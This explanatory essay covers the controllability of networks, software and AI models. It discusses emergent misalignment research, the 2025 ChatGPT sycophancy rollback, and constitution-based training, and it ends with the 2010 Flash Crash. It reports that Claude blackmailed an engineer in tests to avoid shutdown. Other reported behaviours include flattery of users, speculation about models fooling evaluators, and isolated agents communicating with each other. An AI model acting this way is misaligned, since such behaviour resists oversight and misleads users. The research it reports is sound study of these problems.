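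In a chain with one input at the start, the energy grew roughly exponentially with the chain's length. In chains of more than seven nodes, small errors could grow more than a trillionfold, so even a computer's rounding errors could keep the chain from reaching its target. The shop has such a chain if it can adjust only its advertising but wants an exact number of parcels packed on Friday, because advertising affects visits, which affect orders, then payments, then packing.

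Networks that need the fewest inputs can be the hardest to steer, because each input has to act through a longer chain of nodes. Chen and colleagues tested 18 real networks and found that 15 were uncontrollable in practice with the smallest set of driver nodes. With more inputs, 17 of the 18 were controllable. Adding one input near the middle of a chain cut the energy needed for control by a factor of almost ten million. Allowing more time also helped.

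Yan and colleagues' formula for sensors also applies to driver nodes, the nodes that receive outside input directly. The energy needed to move a system in the hardest direction grows roughly as e^(N/D), where N is the number of nodes and D is the number of driver nodes. If every node has its own input, the maximum energy grows more slowly than the network. These are worst cases, and moving a system only in easy directions may take far less energy.

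When a linear system has fewer inputs than variables, almost every state has close neighbours that the system can reach only by first moving further away. The shop that adds 7,000 orders to change a queue by seven is an example. Similarly, a cloud service might have to pass through an overload to reach a safer state.

### How many responses does a regulator need?

W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), looked at control in terms of variety. Suppose the shop rents its servers by the hour and needs 5 for low traffic, 10 for normal traffic and 15 for high traffic.

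| Traffic | Rent 5 | Rent 10 | Rent 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Exactly enough | 5 spare | 10 spare |
| Normal | 5 short | Exactly enough | 5 spare |
| High | 10 short | 5 short | Exactly enough |

If the shop must always rent ten servers, the three traffic levels lead to three different outcomes. If it can choose between two numbers of servers, there will still be at least two outcomes. It needs three choices, one for each traffic level, to have exactly enough servers every time. Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this: the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

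*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page from the online encyclopaedia Principia Cybernetica, writes the law as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the variety of outcomes, disturbances and responses, measured as logarithms so that division becomes subtraction. K is the variety that the system absorbs passively, as when a queue smooths out a short peak in traffic.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a limited tautology and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may cause designers to miss good options. The table shows why this criticism is reasonable. The law holds in the table because no single number of servers gives the same outcome at two traffic levels. If the shop cares only about having enough servers, it can rent 15 all the time, and one response deals with all three disturbances. Similarly, a server that refuses new requests whenever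 50 are waiting can limit its queue whether a surge comes from retries, an advertisement or an attack. The law is still a useful warning to anyone who needs a precise outcome and has few responses available.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

In 1970, Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states that an optimal regulator that is as simple as possible must be a homomorphic image of the system, which is a simplified copy that may treat several states of the original as one. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcomes vary as little as possible. The theorem is narrower than its title, which suggests that nobody can control a system without a model of it. For the shop, the simplest optimal regulator is the rule "five for low, ten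 for normal, 15 for high". It is a model of the traffic only in the sense that its choice depends on the traffic level and nothing else.

The condition about simplicity matters because a regulator can do just as good a job without its choices depending on traffic alone. For example, if two data centres could supply the servers equally well, it could toss a coin to choose between them. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby proved their claim only for some good regulators. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes further criticism of the loose definitions of "model" and "goodness". The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

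Virgo and colleagues prove another theorem, about regulators that sense only part of their surroundings. Whenever such a regulator succeeds, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs that it updates as it senses more. But those beliefs may be trivial, and the interpretation is optional. For example, an observer could interpret the server that refuses requests as having only one belief, about whether its queue is full. Neither theorem shows that engineers must understand a whole cloud service to keep it stable. But they must distinguish between conditions that need different responses, so they depend on what they can observe.

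### Conversations as a control process

Kalman's test needs a matrix that describes the system, and a language model is far too nonlinear for one matrix to describe. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Apple researchers, estimates controllability from samples instead. It treats a conversation with a model that generates text or images as a control process, where the user's messages are the inputs and a program measures one property of each answer, such as its length.

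The reachable set from an opening contains every value of that property that users can produce with some series of messages after a chosen number of turns. The model is controllable on a set of values if it can reach all of them from every opening. Suppose users can get both formal and informal stories after opening with "Hello", but only formal ones after "Dear Sir". Informal stories are reachable from "Hello", but the model is not controllable across both styles. Cheng and colleagues allowed a tenth of openings to be exceptions in their experiments.

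Suppose a property has ten possible values, and a tester wants to find every value that at least 5 percent of the sampled messages produce. The chance that m independent samples all miss one such value is at most 0.95^m, so the chance that they miss any of the ten is at most 10 × 0.95^m. Setting this bound to 0.05 gives m = ln(0.005)/ln(0.95), or about 103.3, so 104 samples give 95 percent confidence. In general, with N values, a precision of p and an error probability of δ, the tester needs m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N)/ln(1 − p)) samples, however the model works inside.

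Those 104 samples cover only one opening. To be 95 percent confident about nine tenths of all openings, a tester needs roughly 64 openings with 198 samples each, or nearly 12,700 conversations, according to the study's second formula. This assumes the tester also accepts a 5 percent error in the estimated set.

If the only values are "safe" and "unsafe", 72 samples from one opening are enough at the same precision. But they reliably reveal only unsafe answers that at least 5 percent of the sampled messages produce. To find unsafe answers that one message in a million produces, the tester needs about 3.7 million samples. The guarantee also applies only to the kinds of message sampled, so an attacker's unusual message may get an answer that the tester had classed as unreachable.

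Cheng and colleagues tested three small language models, putting five examples in the first message and allowing five turns. The table shows the share of requested values that each model could reach from at least 90% of openings.

| Property requested | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality of a story | Below 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average word length, from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
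| Length of a string, from 1 to 10 characters | Below 80% | Below 80% | 80% |
| Even or odd number | Below 100% | 100% | Below 100% |

Success at one task did not reliably predict success at another. Qwen3-4B had full control of formality but very little control of word length, where it often fell back on stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". SmolLM3-3B usually gave the kind of number requested but was not fully controllable, because a good average can include openings from which one of the two answers cannot be reached. Without examples, none of the models had full control of formality within five turns. Feedback often made them overshoot, even though it included both the requested score and the one they had produced.

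Image models had similar trouble. When asked for between zero and 20 objects, the best of them, FLUX-s, had a median error of about 3.5 objects. FLUX-s and SDXL could produce the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between the request and the result was below 0.1, so users could not reliably get the saturation they wanted.

Control improved with size among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Even the largest missed the requested formality by an average of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random answers would miss by 0.33. Leading models are much larger and probably do far better at such simple tasks, so the sampling method is likely to stay useful longer than the scores.

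### What carries over to software

Many of the results on driver nodes and energy assume a linear system with fixed rules. This assumption can work well near a point of balance. Kalman's test correctly predicts that a person can balance a nearly upright stick on one palm, because moving the hand changes the stick's speed, which then changes its position. But a system can fail the test and still be controllable. Liu and Barabási describe a car at rest with its wheels straight. Its linear approximation cannot turn or move sideways, so it fails the test, yet drivers get into tight parking spaces by combining steering, driving and reversing. Engineers may likewise be able to steer software with a sequence of actions whose combined effect a linear model does not capture.

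Nonlinear systems can also undergo changes that no input can reverse. In another of Liu and Barabási's examples, one variable can grow but never shrink. The number of emails a shop has sent and the amount of customer data thieves have copied both behave this way. Rollback can restore the software, but it cannot unsend the emails or recover the copied data from the thieves. Theorists have no general test that identifies exactly which nonlinear systems are controllable.

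Software states are also discrete. For a network of on/off switches, finding inputs that lead to a chosen state is NP-hard, so no known fast method works in every case. Mathematicians can rewrite a network of N switches as a linear system, but that system has 2^N variables, which is more than a billion for 30 switches.

Engineers also need an accurate map of the system's dependencies, but their map will not show unintended ones. In a complex adaptive system, steering may itself change the dependencies. If the shop offers a discount whenever its queue is short, customers may learn to wait for one, which changes how the next discount affects the queue.

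Safety requires much less than full controllability, because operators only have to keep a service within an acceptable region, not be able to bring it into every possible state. In Alvaro and colleagues' model, it was enough to keep the queue below the tipping point of about 65 requests. Controllability does not guarantee safety either, since a system may leave the safe region on its way to a target or drift out again afterwards. Giving every user full control over a language model's answers would be dangerous, because malicious users could make the model produce harmful ones.

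### Is advanced AI uncontrollable in principle?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the much broader claim, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He defines the problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He focuses on what he considers the hardest case, an AI system that is far more capable than people and repeatedly improves itself.

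A self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" can illustrate Yampolskiy's main argument. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it does not wait for a command and stops at a gym, because it judges that the passenger would benefit from a workout. People may give harmful orders if they make the decisions, but letting the AI decide means they are no longer in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that neither arrangement provides both control and safety.

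Yampolskiy is right that human command does not guarantee safety, but his conclusion follows only if control and safety are both all or nothing. If a car obeys its passenger except when stopping would cause a crash, the passenger loses a little control and is much safer. This is close to what Yampolskiy calls implicit control, and most passengers would say they were in control of such a car.

Yampolskiy also demands complete safety, arguing that partial safety is meaningless when human survival is at stake. Small risks do add up, which is a good reason to be strict. A 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year amounts to about 63 percent over 1,000 years. But cutting the annual risk to 0.001 percent would reduce the 1,000-year risk to about 1 percent, so partial safety can be worth a great deal.

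Focusing on the hardest case also limits the argument, because engineers who failed to control the most difficult system might still control easier ones, as they presumably could if they had succeeded. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, and leaves the cases in between to future work. He expects technology to force people to face the hardest case eventually, but that is a forecast about what people will build.

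A proof that AI cannot be controlled would have to cover every possible design. Yampolskiy himself quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that a single counterexample would refute such a claim. In one proof that Yampolskiy reproduces from another author, somebody removes the safeguards from a safe AI program and distributes copies. This does not show that the original program was uncontrollable, although it is a serious problem for governments.

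Yampolskiy's strongest point is that people who believe advanced AI can be controlled have not proved it either. He found mostly personal opinions and rough probabilities, including one estimate of about 80 percent for success at a narrow form of alignment. This is a good reason to doubt confident promises of control, but it does not show that control is impossible. When a system fails Kalman's test, engineers can identify the exact combination of variables that their inputs cannot change, while Yampolskiy does not identify anything comparable in an advanced AI system.

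## Can a trained AI model be corrected like ordinary software?

Users can steer a trained language model with messages, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but the messages don't change the model itself. If it keeps behaving badly, its developers have to correct it. A programmer fixed the shop's delivery program by adding one character to a faulty comparison, but a trained model has no such line to fix. The ordinary code that runs it mostly multiplies and adds, and does the same thing whether the answer turns out good or bad, because the difference lies in the model's parameters.

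*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes language models as "grown, not built". Researchers had found that a single neuron often responds to unrelated concepts. More recently, however, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of models, thinks that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" in one model have one main function, according to thezvi in *I Can See Everything*. A pole is roughly one of the two directions in which a neuron can respond. But a developer who knew every neuron's function would still have to work out which neurons to change, because a habit such as flattery may depend on many neurons that also do useful work.

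### How one correction changes other answers

Developers usually correct a model by fine-tuning it on examples of the behaviour they want. For each example, a training program measures the model's error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, without identifying a single parameter at fault.

Suppose the shop's delivery-cost model has only two parameters, £2 per kilogram and £1 per 100 kilometres. It predicts £4 for a 1 kg parcel going 200 km, but the courier charges £5. One training step raises the first parameter by 20p and the second by 40p, and the prediction becomes £5. However, the same step raises the prediction for a 5 kg parcel going 100 km from £11, which was correct, to £12.40, so it creates a larger error than the one it fixed.

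In a model like this, correcting one order changes the prediction for another by ηe(x · x′), where e is the error in the first order, η sets the step size, and x · x′ measures the overlap between the two orders. The overlap is the product of their weights plus the product of their distances in hundreds of kilometres. Here it is 1 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 7, so with η at 0.2 and e at £1, the prediction changes by £1.40. For small steps, large models follow roughly the same rule, except that the overlap depends on how much two answers rely on the same parameters, which nobody can see from the wording of the questions.

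Developers can limit the damage by training on both orders together. Parameters of about £1.89 and £1.56 give the right price for both. Training this way protects only the behaviour that somebody thought to include in the training data.

### Are neural networks complex adaptive systems?

In 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued that deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems, and that ordinary engineering is therefore not enough to make them safe. A network's layers and parameters interact and change together during training. Attempts to control complex adaptive systems often backfire, as when a city builds a motorway to relieve congestion and attracts enough new drivers to make the congestion worse.

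Engineers usually depend on reliable parts, separate modules and redundancy. Steinhardt thought that feedback and interaction made true modules almost impossible to achieve. He thought redundancy would even make a network harder to correct, because blocking one part may have little effect if others do a similar job. He also expected some systems to develop goals that nobody gave them, such as self-preservation.

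He therefore warned against training a model with error-prone evaluators and gradually improving them, since the model could learn to fool the weak evaluators and get better at it as the evaluators improved. He compared this to giving patients low doses of antibiotics, which lets resistant bacteria survive. He also did not expect fine-tuning to repair a model whose earlier training had left it with unsafe goals.

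One objection to treating a trained model as a complex adaptive system is that neurons are not agents. Holland's complex adaptive systems consist of agents that learn, while a neuron follows a fixed formula. Steinhardt accepted the difference but replied that groups of neurons might come to behave like agents, much as a compulsion can take hold in a human brain. This is speculative. He argued more convincingly that a model is part of a larger system of users, companies and other models, which do adapt. Models can also be hard to keep apart. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated.

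The objection also looks weaker once training is separated from use. A frozen model is by itself no more adaptive than the Game of Life, but during training each parameter changes in response to all the others. Developers correct models by training them, so Steinhardt's description fits best when they try to repair one.

A critic called the argument partly circular, because complex systems are unsurprisingly hard to control if "complex" means "hard to understand". Defining complexity by interaction and adaptation avoids this circularity, but the claim that neural networks are hard to correct then needs separate evidence, which examples from traffic and ecosystems cannot provide.

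The same critic pointed out that Steinhardt's examples mostly describe single attempts at control. City planners can learn from their first motorway, just as developers can learn from a failed repair. This seems right, provided the developers' tests reveal the failure. Steinhardt wrote that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks, though he expected them to become so.

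### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Tests may not reveal a failure if the training data don't fully determine the model's behaviour. Suppose that in all the shop's past orders, the weight in kilograms equalled the distance in hundreds of kilometres. Charging £2 per kilogram and £1 per 100 km fits these orders perfectly, but so does charging £1 per kilogram and £2 per 100 km. Both models predict £9 for a 3 kg parcel going 300 km, and no test on past orders could distinguish them. But for a 5 kg parcel going 100 km, one predicts £11 and the other £7.

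In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a general problem in which the same training process can produce many models that score equally well on data like the training data but behave differently in real use. A shop that retrains its model every night could therefore get one that handles unusual orders differently, even if the test score stays the same. Testers can tell such models apart by trying cases missing from the training data, but they have to think of the right cases.

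### When later parts compensate for removed ones

Steinhardt's point about redundancy has some direct support. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off a language model's attention layers, which carry information between the words of a text, one at a time. Another layer often compensated for the missing one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar effects for attention heads, the smaller units within these layers, across models of different sizes and families. The compensation is usually incomplete. For example, if a head adds 1.0 to the score of the right word, removing it might lower the score by only 0.4, because later parts of the model make up the other 0.6.

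*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains part of one case of "self-repair" in a language model, and the explanation is more ordinary than the term suggests. Three heads copied a person's name to the output, and two later heads lowered the scores of names that already looked likely. When researchers removed the copying heads, the later heads had less to lower, so the name's score partly recovered without any parameter changing. Those two heads accounted for 39 percent of the compensation, and other heads worked differently.

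Self-repair still makes faults harder to locate. Removing a part to see what it does may make it look less important than it is, and deleting a part that helps cause a fault may leave much of the fault in place. However, McGrath and colleagues also found that removing a layer usually affected only a few later layers, which is looser coupling than Steinhardt's doubts about modules would suggest.

### Emergent misalignment

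In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with code containing security holes that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It praised Nazis, for example, and gave dangerous medical advice. A version trained on secure code did not. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

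How often it happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the results were interesting, but 6 percent on 48 questions registered in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate, and it is still high for a model whose new training data contained only code.

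Training a model on bad advice can cause the same kind of misalignment as training it on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed this for eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because people are less likely to notice subtle errors in training data.

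*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why training on bad car advice could lead a model to suggest bank robbery. It suggests that models learn to imitate many characters from their initial training data, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If an example fits a malicious character better than a helpful one, training on it may shift the model towards that character in every subject. On this account, the two answers overlap, in the sense of the delivery example, because both depend on the parameters that determine the character.

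Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They compared its internal activity before and after fine-tuning and identified a pattern associated with toxic characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This pattern looks like one of Holland's lever points. It is also the closest thing in these experiments to a faulty line of code, though the researchers had to narrow 2.1 million patterns to ten to find it.

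The effect does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 openly available models twice each on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models became more misaligned both times, and three others did so once. Those two were the only models tested above 200 billion parameters, except for an early version of one of them that had not yet been trained as an assistant. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment in all four models it tested, including two openly available ones of more than 200 billion parameters. The larger models that companies most want to use may therefore be the most susceptible.

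Some of the damage may also be predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity that particular questions produced in a model before fine-tuning to partly predict how well it would behave on those questions afterwards.

### Repairs that pass the tests

Emergent misalignment at first seemed easy to repair. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, further training on about 200 harmless examples removed it from the test results. In five of the seven runs that produced the effect, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping the training sooner, while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. This worked because models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In one run, a model had learned 93 percent of the task after eight of 40 steps, with no significant misalignment.

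Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that several apparent repairs had only hidden the fault. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They asked the model eight general questions 100 times each and got no misaligned answers. By the rule of three, 800 clean answers give an upper bound of just under 0.4 percent on the rate of misaligned answers to questions like those. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned.

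Training on a mix of insecure code and ordinary conversations had a similar result. With 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of standard questions, but the figure rose to 22.3 percent when the instructions resembled the coding examples. Models could still fail in this way after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations, 50 times as many as Wang and colleagues' model had needed to pass their tests.

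The standard questions missed this latent defect because they never mentioned fish, much as CrowdStrike's tests missed its defect because they never used the 21st field. CrowdStrike's engineers could have listed all 21 fields, but nobody can list every feature of the training data that might bring a fault back. Early stopping has the same weakness. When Schreiber and Goldstein tried more demanding prompts, one of their two most affected models held up about as well as its safely trained copy, but the other behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

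The repairs were still worth making because they often removed the misbehaviour from ordinary conversations and made it less common when the cues were present. But passing the old tests is not enough to show that the repairs worked.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI had to correct a model already in wide use after an update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It tried to please users, sometimes by encouraging their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and that each had looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

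The combined model also generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, which could raise the score because people often like being agreed with. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the automated tests and user trial and released it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's specification for its models discouraged it.

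The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had enough evidence of a problem to change the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which reduced the problem within hours. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Willison (2025) compared the company's explanation to a good report on a software outage.

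Rollback works well for trained models because a company that has kept the old parameters can restore them all without knowing which of the new ones caused the fault. But it also loses the improvements made since then. After rolling back a sycophantic model, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and decided that concerns about behaviour could block a release even when the measurements looked good.

### Constitutions as specifications

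The document OpenAI had failed to test against is called the Model Spec. Anthropic has a similar one, a constitution for its Claude models. Both are specifications, but programmers don't turn them into code the way they do the two lines about delivery charges. A constitution affects a model mainly through training. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to write documents and conversations that fit the constitution, then trains new models on them.

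Unlike the shop's rule about £50 orders, a constitution has to use words that need interpreting, such as "harmful". Developers often have another model judge whether an answer breaks a rule, and its judgement can change with the number of rules it is given. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that recommended melatonin, a sleep aid, for a 10-year-old without suggesting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the answer broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the answer against the Model Spec, which contains the rule.

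Every judge model tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. A company that adds a rule after each failure may therefore weaken enforcement of its existing rules. Clearer wording and extra training for the judge helped, but prompting it to reason in a structured way did not reliably help.

A specification can settle questions that training examples leave open. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values, since the fine-tuning examples were consistent with either set.

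### When a correction carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a correction that spread in the way developers wanted. The tests put Claude in fictional situations where it could advance its goals by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22 percent of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

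Examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice were much less like the tests, yet they improved the test results as much as the largest set of near-copies did, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The model also did better on a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 percent.

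Anthropic's released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near-copies of the blackmail tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. In further experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of training on the constitution also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

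This is good evidence that a correction can change behaviour that nobody trained directly, and that developers can learn from failed attempts. But it comes from one company's models and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success. Training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI made little difference in realistic tests, and any effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The two companies used different models and documents, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

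In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues, at the same company, had a similar experience. Their first attempt also had narrow effects, and they needed many experiments to find training that did better. Developers do not yet seem able to tell in advance which corrections will carry over to other contexts.

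Developers can still learn something from imperfect tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on one test also tended to behave better in real use. Such tests are therefore useful for choosing between two versions of a model, even if they cannot show how often either will misbehave.

Repeated correction is also becoming easier. *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, a German magazine article, describes an Anthropic system that searches the research literature, proposes a training method, tries it and keeps what works. By August 2026 it had improved results for all ten kinds of misbehaviour it worked on, without reducing the models' general abilities. However, the system measured each improvement on a test designed for that fault, and Sonnet 4.5 had also done very well on tests that resembled its training.

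Developers could avoid some of this guesswork if they knew which part of training had produced a fault. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. OpenAI did something similar by hand when it traced sycophancy partly to a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings. Developers can change a reward in one place, like a line of code, but they have to retrain the model to find out what else the change affects.

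## What control is lost once such systems are embedded across society?

When an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, OpenAI could restore the previous version because it controlled the whole service. No single company controls many of the systems that a society depends on. An online shop, for example, takes payments through a bank, sends parcels with a courier, and competes with rivals whose programs react to its prices. Each company can change its own software without asking the others, and nobody can restore the earlier versions of all of it at once.

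### Systems without a common designer

Sommerville and colleagues call such an arrangement a coalition of systems (*Large-Scale Complex IT Systems*, 2012). Separate organisations own and manage its parts, which work together because it suits their owners. Members may be rivals, and they can join, leave or change at any time. They agree on how to exchange messages, but nobody designs the coalition as a whole.

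Software engineers usually assume that a system's owner controls its development, that people make decisions for technical reasons, and that the problem and the system's boundaries are clear. Sommerville and colleagues argue that none of this holds in a coalition of separately owned systems. If a fault lies between a shop's program and a courier's, no chief engineer can decide which company should fix it, and the courier may refuse a sensible change because it would also help a competitor.

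Sommerville and colleagues think that software engineering has dealt very well with complicated systems, at least where one organisation controls everything, but not with systems in which the relationships between parts keep changing. They probably go too far in saying that the usual assumptions never hold in a coalition. For example, an exchange can set rules for everyone who trades on it, and rival firms obey the same laws.

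### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Their main example is the Flash Crash, in which US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and shares. It begins with the E-mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

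At 2:32 pm, with prices already falling that day, a fund company later identified as Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale went.

That rule created a feedback loop. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program tries to sell 900 in the next. Other traders buy some of these and quickly resell them to one another, which raises the volume to 40,000. The program now tries to sell 3,600, although no more people want to keep the contracts than before. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that trading volume per minute during the crash and recovery was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

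| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Buyers' orders cover about 100,000 E-mini contracts |
| 2:32 pm | The selling program starts |
| 2:40 pm | Buyers' orders cover about 15,000 contracts |
| 2:45:28 pm | Buyers' orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts; the E-mini is down 5.1 percent since 2:32, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumes and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
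| 2:49 pm | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
| 2:50 pm | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| 3:08 pm | The E-mini is close to its price before the fall |

The exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds, as it is designed to do when it detects that further orders could set off a cascade of falling prices. In the 23 minutes after the pause, the E-mini rose 6.4 percent.

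Individual shares kept falling because many of their buyers had left. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, describes interviews in which SEC staff asked trading firms why they had stopped trading. Prices were moving so fast that firms reached their own limits on losses and risk, and many could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. Stopping was a sensible precaution for each firm, but it left sellers with almost nobody to trade with. Some automatic orders to sell at any price were then filled at stub quotes, placeholder offers that traders set far from the real price and do not expect anyone to accept. More than 20,000 trades took place at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 pm prices.

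No software bug caused the crash, according to Sommerville and colleagues. The selling program sold at the rate its users had chosen, and the firms' safety limits stopped their trading as intended.

### Disputes about the cause

FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that Waddell & Reed denied disrupting the market. The timing partly supports the company, because it sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 while prices were stable or rising. But Berman points out that the order did its damage by changing how other traders behaved, which took several minutes. A sale of that size would therefore not cause a crash in all conditions, though it may have been enough to cause one that afternoon.

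Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, made the crash worse by taking the last available buy orders ahead of slower traders. They also concluded that these firms did not cause the crash, although many people blamed them for it.

In 2015, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to mislead other traders. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that Sarao admitted this. One program's false orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all offers to sell the E-mini that day, but the program cancelled them at 2:40 pm, before the steepest part of the fall.

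*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined the E-mini's order records to the millisecond. It found that offers as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no relationship to later price changes, and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. Sarao's guilty plea does not contradict this, since it establishes that his orders were illegal and helped to unbalance the market, but not that prices would have held without them. He was sentenced to one year's home detention (Bloomberg, *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing*, 2020).

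Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) suggest in *The Flash Crash* that links between markets broke down. Traders normally link markets by buying where a price is lower and selling where it is higher, so a large seller in one market indirectly reaches buyers in all of them. Menkveld (2017) shows in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that prices for the same share began to differ unusually between exchanges seconds before the steep fall. This qualifies Sommerville and colleagues' statement that there were no warning signs, although researchers identified this one years afterwards and it would have given operators only seconds to act.

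Even the effect of the pause is uncertain. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with starting the recovery because it gave traders time to enter new orders. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a large fund linked to the same index had been arriving later and later. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports began to be marked as late. Traders may have come back because they could now recognise old prices, because of the pause, or both. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary.

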